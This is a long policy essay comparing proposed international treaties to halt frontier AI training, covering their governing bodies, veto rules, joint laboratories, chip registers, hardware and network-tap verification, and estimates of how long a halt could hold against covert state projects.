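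The United States and China would probably each refuse to join without a veto. The vetoes have a precedent in the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met from 1973 to settle questions about their missile treaties. But the vetoes also apply to challenge inspections, so each government could block visits to sites in its own country. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, although under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Each superpower would still have its own intelligence services and inspectors at the other's declared sites, but a covert project would be at an undeclared site, where challenge inspections matter most.

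Appointments also need consensus, so the CTB would have no director-general if the two governments couldn't agree on one. Something similar happened at the World Trade Organization, where the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear cases.

The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spreads power more widely. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a conference in which every member has one vote. The conference sets policy and elects ten members of a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats. No member has a veto, and a simple majority can approve a challenge inspection. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change a training threshold, even if the United States and China both opposed the change.

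Neither superpower is likely to accept that, but most other countries would prefer it, and not only for the votes. In the two-member version, the CTB must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, so a country that registers its data centres gives a list of them to two foreign intelligence services. The ISIA would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A run could also go ahead if the ISIA had not replied within 30 days, unless it had asked for more time.

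### How a training threshold would come down

Suppose researchers find a better training method despite the ban. The CTB tests a model trained with about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and finds that it does as well as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP did a year earlier. To keep the same level of protection, the compute ceiling has to fall to a third of its current level.

The CTB's director-general ordinarily has to propose the cut to the Executive Council, where either member can veto it. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can order the cut immediately, but the order lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Article III does not specify whether the director-general could reissue the order on day 31.

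A laboratory ten days into a permitted run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, using 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed, would have used about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly more than the new ceiling allows, so it would have to stop. The run would end if both governments approved the cut. If either refused, the laboratory could resume after 30 days and finish 13 days later. The CTB can also pause a whole class of runs if monitoring shows worrying abilities. Such a pause has no time limit but is subject to the same vetoes.

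The United States or China can block the new ceiling alone. Any other country can complain to the Council, suggest an amendment that the Council can ignore, or raise the matter at the next review conference, which could be three years away. It can also leave the treaty, but only by giving up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Such a country would probably have to accept a ceiling it thought unjustified.

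The vetoes prevent either superpower from raising the ceiling alone, but a fixed ceiling permits more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after three years of deadlock a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more than GPT-4 used. Negotiators could instead have the ceiling fall by a set fraction every year unless both governments agreed to hold it. A government that blocked every decision would then make the halt stricter.

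The director-general can also order a lower maximum size for clusters allowed outside monitored facilities, but a 30-day order would achieve much less here than it would against a training run. A training run can be stopped in an afternoon, but finding and moving thousands of newly covered small clusters takes months. Article V allows 120 days for this, and few owners would hurry to comply with an order that might lapse.

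### Institutions in the other plans

*A Narrow Path* proposes three bodies in Phase 1 to build an oversight system "that does not collapse over time". The International AI Safety Commission (IASC) would set and supervise the international rules, the International AI Tribunal (IAIT) would be a court for disputes, and the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be the joint laboratory. The court is an important difference from MIRI's agreement, under which a complaint against China goes to a council where China has a veto.

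In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar set of bodies in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. A framework convention states general aims first and leaves binding rules to later protocols, as governments did with the ozone layer. The proposed AI protocol could create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a laboratory and a way to settle disputes. Under the proposal, a core group of countries could start, but the rules should eventually apply to everyone.

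| Plan | Political decisions | Supervision | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | United States and China, each with a veto | Coalition Technical Body, plus both countries' inspectors | None during the halt |
| Draft on the MIRI book's website | Conference of all members and a 15-seat council, by majority | International Superintelligence Agency | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | International AI Safety Commission | The commission and national regulators | GUARD |
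| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Council | Standards and monitoring agency | Yes, for work above a "tolerable" risk |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Member states | Network of national AI safety institutes, which can order a pause | None |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | United States and China | National regulators, with auditors from the other side | None; existing companies continue |

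### One laboratory for the whole world

The best-known version of the single laboratory is MAGIC, a consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. Companies could still build narrow AI. The consortium would be highly secure, focused on safety and funded by all its members. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis didn't try to show that governments would agree to it.

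The proposals differ in what the laboratory may do. Scholefield and colleagues would have MAGIC take over development above 10²⁴ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10²³ FLOP and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over what GPT-4 used. Cass-Beggs and colleagues set thresholds by risk instead of compute, and nobody could build above the second threshold until safety methods exist. Bilge and Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, so GUARD draws on both MAGIC and Bilge's laboratory.

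The upper limit on a joint laboratory matters more than the lower one, because without it a single builder could still reach superintelligence. With a firm upper limit, the arrangement is a halt with one supervised exception. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which implies that GUARD would also have to stop short of it.

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI and an international body wouldn't either. Yet they suggest that governments might require a globally monitored development project before lifting the restrictions. They therefore disagree with MAGIC's supporters mainly about when to solve alignment. Bilge's laboratory would study it while building more advanced models, whereas MIRI wants it solved before anyone builds them.

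Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. One laboratory could hire most of that smaller group, which would also keep them out of covert projects. Starting in 1994, the International Science and Technology Center similarly paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. AI researchers would cost far more, since companies now pay the best of them millions of dollars a year. Governments would also want their own citizens on the staff, and some of them would report back to those governments.

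The laboratory would have to protect its models from outsiders and from its own members. If American and Chinese engineers worked on the same system, both governments would soon know how to build it, and either could use that knowledge if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues mention two safeguards for ordinary data centres that might help. Each country could have a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or governments could put important facilities in third countries, much as Plan A would. In a joint laboratory, either safeguard would also let one government wreck the whole project.

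CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, must publish its results. An AI laboratory couldn't safely do the same, because its published methods would help covert projects. It would have to give members services instead, such as access to a medical model that stayed on its own computers. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to share its benefits equitably among signatories, but countries would disagree about what "equitably" means. The United States and China would together receive about 42 per cent if shares followed contributions to the UN budget, but about 21 per cent if they followed population. The American share would fall from 22 per cent to 4.

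A reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the plan more acceptable to industry. Shares could also compensate the companies that had to close their own frontier projects. But shareholders would expect a better product every year, which is one of the pressures a joint laboratory should remove.

A single laboratory would have no competitors, so its managers could spend a year investigating a worrying result without falling behind. Guards and auditors would have only one site to cover. Enforcement would be simpler, because inspectors who found a large training run elsewhere wouldn't have to judge whether it was safe. Countries that feared losing the benefits of advanced AI would have a reason to join.

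Concentrating the work in one laboratory also has drawbacks. One containment failure could release the world's most capable AI, and no independent team would have had a comparable model with which to check the laboratory's safety claims beforehand. The host country would have its army around the site and could seize it in a crisis, and a rival that expected this might attack first. Scher and colleagues warn that, if the present race continues, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. A joint laboratory would answer to many governments, but its director and senior engineers would control the system day to day, and the delegates supervising them might not understand it.

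Governments have considered a single owner for a dangerous technology before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Americans would have given up their own bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union refused and tested its first bomb in 1949. An international AI laboratory would face a similar sequencing problem, because American companies would have to hand over their best models, or at least stop improving them, before Washington could be sure that Beijing had done the same.

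International projects are also slow. The seven partners in ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect to begin research with it in 2034. Slow progress might be welcome during a halt, but members who had joined for the benefits would lose patience, and a covert project would continue in the meantime.

Plan A avoids a single site by keeping several companies in business under joint audit. Open research would let rivals and outside experts find mistakes, and nobody could seize everything at once. However, auditors would have to watch many more places, and companies with customers and investors would keep pressing both governments to raise the ceiling.

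A joint laboratory seems a poor way to begin a halt. Under a low ceiling, it would do little that monitored companies and universities couldn't do, and it would give governments something to fight over. The case for one is stronger if governments later decide to go beyond the ceiling, because a single laboratory would avoid the race that might restart among several developers.

### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can do

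Aguirre and Belfield both take the IAEA as a model. Its roughly 180 member countries meet once a year, and a board of 35 makes most decisions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to this board, but the two have little in common, since the council has only two members, each with a veto.

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using some 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Its inspectors check whether a country's declarations are correct and complete. If they find a problem, the agency's board can ask for more access and report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can't close a reactor, confiscate uranium or force its way into a building.

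In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency used intelligence from member states to request a special inspection of undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which only asked North Korea to reconsider. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the United States joined nine days later, decisions in which the agency had no part.

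The CTB would have much more authority than the IAEA. It could refuse or pause a training run, have chips switched off and change the limits, and the IAEA has no real equivalent of these powers. When Iran accepted a ceiling on uranium enrichment in 2015, for example, governments negotiated the number and the agency only checked compliance. A closer comparison is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. Neither the United States nor China has given an international body that kind of power over its companies.

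An AI agency with only the IAEA's powers would probably act too slowly. The IAEA's board normally meets five times a year. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 H100s, so a laboratory could start and finish one between meetings.

The IAEA offers a useful precedent for including Taiwan. Taiwan considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. China would have to tolerate this arrangement and could use its veto on the Executive Council to demand something in return.

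### The framework proposed in Barbados

The United Nations is considering something much weaker than any of these bodies. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres closed the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN hosted with Barbados, by calling for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking governments to "begin discussions". Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing AFP, reports that he went further and asked for the framework to be drawn up within the next year, and The Brussels Times gives the same deadline.

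Guterres's proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards and basic transparency requirements, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. It would also include independent evaluation of advanced models and help countries put the rules into practice. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds that governments would report serious incidents across borders. None of these elements would limit training or give anyone the power to stop it. Guterres told reporters that the framework was not meant to stop innovation, and WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming that one approach would suit every country.

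Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing statement as a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also cited Renata Dwan and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who wrote that neither the United States nor China had supported earlier central safety initiatives. French President Emmanuel Macron said by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. Six countries had signed it two weeks earlier. He wanted companies to have to accept its principles to gain access to markets.

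Many governments couldn't yet carry out such a framework. Rich countries have around 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and poor countries have six, according to UN figures reported by Mediafax. Guterres has proposed a fund for training and equipment, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the closing statement named no donors. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wants an off switch for AI services to be a condition of sale, and wants laboratories to pay if one of their agents hacks a bank in her country. An off switch would let Barbados stop using a dangerous model, but it couldn't stop a company elsewhere from training one.

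The UN has broad participation, which MIRI's council lacks. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries were joining a discussion of AI for the first time. A framework they helped write could give a later treaty body common tests and incident reports, and a membership ready to use them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and says he will urge his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI. The successor will inherit the one-year deadline and the job of persuading Washington and Beijing.

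## Verification and the time it takes to build

An agency with strong legal powers would still need to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, explains why inspectors would start with chips. Large clusters can be detected, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and engineers can measure how much computing a chip does. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

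Owners would first declare their chips, and inspectors would check the declarations against factory and sales records. Small clusters would then move to registered sites, where inspectors could visit and install equipment to monitor the computing. Banned research would be the hardest thing to detect, because monitoring chips provides little evidence of it. A failure in an early step would weaken the later ones, since inspectors can't monitor a site they haven't found.

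### Declaring and counting the chips

The agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work on the same task. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would need monitoring. The threshold for a fast link is 25 gigabits a second, well above a home internet connection, so people playing games together online would not have to register their computers.

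Phones and personal computers can probably stay off the register too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. But if a frontier run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1 per cent of that is half of MIRI's ceiling, so small groups of specialised chips still matter.

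A declaration covers only the chips that the owner admits to having. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because some owners would refuse to take part, and the US and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Domestic authorities would also have to search for undeclared chips. Article V of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, which would create the International Superintelligence Agency, suggests that they use distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and involve the police if they suspect smuggling.

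Inspectors could also compare the total with what the supply chain has produced. The research institute Epoch AI's public dataset *AI chips*, last updated on 24 November 2026, includes sales estimates drawn from financial reports and company disclosures. Epoch AI also estimates production from the silicon wafers, packaging and fast memory that chip designers use each quarter. A government with access to the factories could use the same method to estimate output even if a seller's books were incomplete. Epoch AI does not yet track Huawei or Cambricon separately, so its count is weak for China's own chips.

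Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Suppose factory records implied that 10 million AI chips existed and owners had declared 9.8 million. Some of the missing 200,000 would be broken or unsold. If the factory estimate could be wrong by 2 per cent, the whole gap might be a counting error, or the missing chips might be in two clusters, each as large as the one that probably trained GPT-6 Astra. Inspectors would have to trace individual chips by serial number to find out.

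Satellite images offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of sites, including one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. Images can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing.

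### Whether governments could find 98.5 per cent

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly because there are few chip suppliers. As Astral Codex Ten explains, most of the chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

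According to *If Anyone Builds It*, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. The prospects of detection are unclear at 1,000 and worse below 100. The time needed to build verification therefore depends on how many chips are in small sites and how good the customer records are.

Public data would fall far short of 98.5 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI clusters by computing power in early 2025. The database included 20 to 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s but only about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale in China. Governments can demand records that researchers never see, so this doesn't refute Plan A, but most of the evidence would have to come from companies and governments with something to lose by providing it. Smuggled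 chips are a particular problem because their sales records lead to the wrong owner.

Even a small percentage of missed chips can be a large number. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 1.5 per cent of those is 3 million. If China had 15 per cent of the total, roughly its share today, 1.5 per cent of its stock would be 450,000. The Center for a New American Security's highest estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone is similar, at several hundred thousand. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. By that measure, finding 98.5 per cent of chips gives less protection as the world's stock grows, even without better algorithms.

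In *Additional research for Plan A*, researchers at the AI Futures Project write that they had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. Nobody has yet tried to trace a national stock of AI chips under a treaty, so the estimate is far too imprecise to justify its decimal place.

### Moving chips and inspecting sites

Large data centres could stay where they are, so only the smaller clusters would have to move. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that locating the large sites would take days or weeks, but that moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites may need more space. Running 100,000 H100s from small clusters would take about 150 megawatts. MIRI's 120-day deadline would be hard to meet wherever power is short, and inspectors might have to accept some chips being switched off until there was room for them.

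Governments could stage the deadlines by cluster size, as in MIRI's six-stage scenario. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. Staged deadlines would give inspectors time to build up their staff, but they would also give a state more time to hide chips.

At a registered site, inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and check how the machines are connected. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes platform attestation, an existing method by which a chip supplies evidence that it is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates. Confidential computing can also confirm which code is running in a protected part of a chip. A country that distrusted Nvidia would gain little from either, because the evidence comes from Nvidia's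 own hardware.

For a permitted training run, inspectors would also read the code and check the developer's estimate of how much computing the run needs. Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't reduce the total by switching to a different number format. Aguirre leaves this problem to a technical standard. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, which protects the developer's secrets but requires inspectors to do much of their analysis on site.

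Arms inspectors have worked under similar limits. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, an August 2026 essay, describes how for two decades Americans stationed outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked shipments from a plant in Utah. Inspectors could watch the gate because missiles had to leave through it, but a data centre's output leaves through a cable, and the owner may be legally bound to keep it private.

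### Monitoring what the chips compute

Inspectors can most easily confirm that chips are off, because they can tell from a large site's power supply whether it is running. Verifying a halt that permits existing models is harder, because inspectors have to distinguish inference from the training of new models.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes building the controls into the chips. Chips could respond to their location, connect only to approved chips, stay below a set speed, or supply cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing used to train a model. Under a metered licence, a chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until a regulator renewed its permission. The regulator would receive measurements of computing but would not need to see anyone's models or data.

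Daily licences would be frequent enough to enforce Aguirre's cap but not MIRI's, which is a thousand times lower. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of top speed would reach MIRI's entire training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Aguirre concedes that as chips become faster, his system would also affect smaller clusters, and eventually single chips. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

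He argues that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. If Anyone Builds It says current chips are not secure enough. Drawing on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, it estimates that controls that could resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions would be possible in months. Both views can be right, because a remote licence might well restrain an American company that wants to stay within the law but would be weaker against a government that owned the building and employed its own chip engineers.

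Built-in controls also require each side to trust chips that the other may have designed. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* reports that during decades of arms control talks, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design both could trust, because each feared the other's spies had tampered with it. Aguirre's final step, in which chips report directly to an international agency, would face the same suspicion.

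The newest designs try to avoid it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. A device attached to the tap turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit, but doesn't reveal the contents. For a model that answers users' questions, *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* describes the process in simplified form:

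1. A glass splitter with no electronics divides the light in the cable and sends a copy of the traffic to the inspectors' computer inside the building.
2. That computer may send out only a counter, a hash and a signature. The owner checks each message before it leaves.
3. The owner keeps the original input for an agreed period.
4. Inspectors choose which answers to audit, either at random or because something looks odd.
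5. The owner copies the input and the model's weights into a sealed room on the site. Computers belonging to each side repeat the calculation there and compare the hashes.
6. If the results match and the treaty allowed the work, a signed message confirming this is all that leaves the room.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, adds that engineers could in principle build such a system from off-the-shelf parts and fit it to existing data centres. The system would depend heavily on guards and physical inspection, because a cable that bypassed the tap would defeat it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the same overview, treats repeated calculation as a first step that zero-knowledge proofs could replace if they become practical. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

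Inspectors can limit cheating by auditing a random sample of the work, without repeating all of it. If a fraction *f* of the answers breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits find none of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*fn*) when *f* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *fn* is about 3. After *n* clean audits, inspectors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/*n* of the answers break the rules. This limit is 1 per cent after 300 audits and 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

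According to the essay, this percentage doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so it represents more computing at a larger site. If 1 per cent of answers corresponded to 1 per cent of the computing, it would equal 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in about a month. A limit of 0.03 per cent would leave 30 chips, which would take more than two and a half years to reach it. A treaty with a low ceiling would therefore need more audits at larger sites.

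Training is harder to check than inference. A run can continue for a long time between saved checkpoints, and its chips constantly exchange data, so repeating part of the run might occupy the whole data centre. Taps on the links inside the building would reveal more. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects the taps to sample the traffic, at least at first, because there is too much to record. He puts their cost at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's, or $10 million to $75 million for a $5 billion site. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* speculates that inspectors could repeat the work of one group of machines if developers used newer methods in which groups train separately and only occasionally exchange results. The machines would have to produce exactly the same result each time.

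Verifying training would be less of an obstacle under MIRI's halt than under Plan A. Most registered sites would only run existing models, and the permitted training runs would be small enough to check by repeating them on a modest cluster. Plan A's audited data centres would have to monitor the training of new frontier models, and the technology for that is the least ready of the verification technologies.

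Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years to have ready, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to groups developing the equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential checks. The shorter estimate is plausible for working equipment, since the remaining tasks look like engineering, but Cankaya stresses that many pieces still need extensive work. Installing the equipment at every registered site would also take longer than building the first few sets.

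### Checking for banned research

A new training method can begin as a few lines of mathematics, so inspectors would have to detect forbidden research mainly through researchers. Under Article IX of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what the treaty forbids and penalises violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. International inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where former AI researchers live and work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble banned ones. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors checking how chips are used could find evidence of forbidden research if the code for a permitted training run contained an unfamiliar method.

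The number of people to watch might be small. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could keep in regular contact with 150 people. But tens of thousands might be able to contribute to the research, and monitoring the whereabouts of so many people who had done nothing wrong would be a serious intrusion that courts in some countries might forbid.

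Interviews would also work badly if a government were organising the research. Britain and the United States learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from a defector in 1989, more than 16 years after Moscow approved its expansion. Whistleblowers are therefore worth protecting, but they can't be relied on to expose a secret programme quickly.

Plan A would make research easier to check by publishing nearly all of it. Planned Obsolescence argues that once people agreed a practice was dangerous, outsiders could check whether a company was using it. The writer works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and recently helped question AI companies about the risk of losing control of their systems. Lawyers reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. A friend compared this to checking a building's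 security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the plans. The writer expects companies to resist full openness and thinks outside auditors are more likely.

Openness would also spread ideas that inspectors can't count or take back. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that limits on data centres might not prevent disaster if researchers found a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. They wanted legal limits on sharing such work, as the United States has for military radar. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to the idea if there was enough political will and a way to reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that if officials from both countries supervised secret research, each government could use a breakthrough without the other knowing.

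This objection is stronger against Plan A than against MIRI's agreement, because Plan A lets companies keep developing better models, while MIRI tries to stop people from coming up with new methods at all. But the agreement's inspectors could never show that nobody had thought of a better method, so their confidence would depend on how slowly a small, closely watched field could make progress.

Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects more broadly that verification depends on human judgment. Equipment can detect a discrepancy, but people have to decide whether it is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, and whether a safety case is sound. In several of Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works and officials explain the warnings away. Penalties for cheating don't solve this, because an official who believes a convenient explanation isn't cheating. Algorism proposes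 that leaders adopt a code of conduct based on truthfulness, responsibility and repairing harm, but inspectors could hardly verify whether leaders followed it. Deciding in advance how to respond to a given reading would help more. If an unexplained gap of 1,000 chips always led to a site visit, an official would find it harder to dismiss.

### What exists and what would take years

| Time needed | Methods | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness |
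|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Satellite images, power records, factory and sales data, site visits, interviews | Where the largest sites are and whether they are running | Little about small sites or what chips compute |
| Weeks to months | Compulsory registers, moving small clusters, basic on-chip controls | Who owns most chips and where they are | Smuggled chips, lack of space at registered sites, capable opponents |
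| One to two years by Plan A's estimate, "a few years" by Oxford's | Network taps and sealed audit rooms | Whether registered sites do only permitted work | Large training runs and undeclared sites |
| Three to seven years | Strong on-chip controls added to existing chips | What chips are doing without moving them to registered sites | Governments must already know where the chips are |
| Six to nine years | Strong controls built into new chips | The same, with stronger security | Older chips remain in use |

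The last two rows add estimates from If Anyone Builds It. Developing strong on-chip controls would take two to five years. Adding them to existing chips might take another one or two years, by the draft's own optimistic estimate, while producing enough new chips might take four. Some of the work could overlap, so the totals are closer to upper limits than forecasts.

Governments could pay for much of this before they agreed on anything. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster development of verification technology among measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research. The most useful project would be a working set of taps and a sealed audit room in a real data centre, with an independent team paid to look for weaknesses. Even at $75 million, the taps would cost about 0.01% of the $670 billion that the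 biggest American technology companies are expected to spend on clusters this year. A regulator could also use the equipment to check a domestic company, or two rival laboratories could use it to check each other, without seeing trade secrets.

A tracing trial would be cheaper still. A government could try to account for every unit of a single chip model sold in one year, which would replace part of the guesswork behind the 98.5 per cent figure with a measurement. Governments could also train inspectors and fund research on making training runs exactly repeatable. Chip designers would have to start on stronger built-in controls now, even though these would not help with a halt agreed next year.

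A halt agreed before the monitoring equipment was ready would have to rely on cruder methods. Both countries could stop all new large training runs, put inspectors inside the biggest data centres, and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't confirm. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first in any case. Satellites and power records could cover sites of about 10,000 chips or more, and police and whistleblowers would have to cover the smaller ones. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle would cost about $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. The halt would also shut down some permitted uses of tool AI, which would give chip owners a strong reason to help finish the monitoring equipment.

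## How long a halt can hold

A halt would weaken over time even if inspectors did their work well, because the world's stock of chips would grow, training methods would improve, and any covert project the inspectors had missed would keep computing. These effects multiply one another, so the result is hard to guess without some arithmetic.

### The time a hidden cluster needs

Suppose a hidden cluster performs *A* FLOP a year and methods improve by a factor *g* a year. An operation performed *s* years into the halt then does as much for a model as *g*ˢ operations would have done on the first day. In a short interval d*s* the cluster adds *A* × *g*ˢ × d*s* of this effective compute. Adding up the intervals from the start to year *t* gives

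*A*(*g*ᵗ − 1) / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If methods don't improve at all, *g* is 1 and the total is simply *A* × *t*. Setting the total equal to a target *T* gives the time the project needs, *t* = ln(1 + *T* ln *g* / *A*) / ln *g*.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of top speed performs about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The target in the table is 10²⁷ FLOP, which is Aguirre's training cap and may be close to what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The third column uses the earlier example's 20 per cent chance that inspectors find the project each year.

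| Yearly improvement in methods | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Chance of discovery by then | Time with 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 years | 83% | 79 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.5 years | 55% | 8.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 37% | 4.1 years |

A project with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long if methods do not improve, but only twice as long if they improve threefold a year. While research continues, finding more of the hidden chips therefore delays the project only a little. Slowing research delays it much more and gives inspectors longer to find it. In the game between Washington and Beijing, where undetected cheating was worth 5 points, inspectors needed a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter it. They would have that chance if methods improved 1.5-fold a year, but not if they improved threefold.

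The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that a project can adopt each new method during training. A project that had to choose its method at the start would do better to wait. If methods improved threefold a year, it would leave its chips idle for about two years and then train for 11 months, finishing after 2.9 years instead of the 2.1 the formula gives. If they improved 1.5 times a year, the best plan would take 5.3 years. Waiting would also make the project harder to find, since idle chips draw little power.

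Chips also fail. If a tenth of them broke each year and the project couldn't replace them, the estimate of 7.9 years with no progress would rise to about 17, while the estimate with threefold progress would rise by only about a month. The formula also leaves out the computing that developers use for experiments and failed runs, the difficulty of hiring staff in secret, and the time needed to collect data, all of which would lengthen the estimate.

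Other omitted factors would shorten the time a halt can hold. A project could start from a stolen or open-weight model, smuggle in more chips, or use existing AI to speed up its research. It could also split the work between secret and monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a country that does its forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then trains on its large monitored ones, where inspectors might notice the new method. If the training were hidden too, inspectors would have no chance to notice it, because they can only monitor chips they know about.

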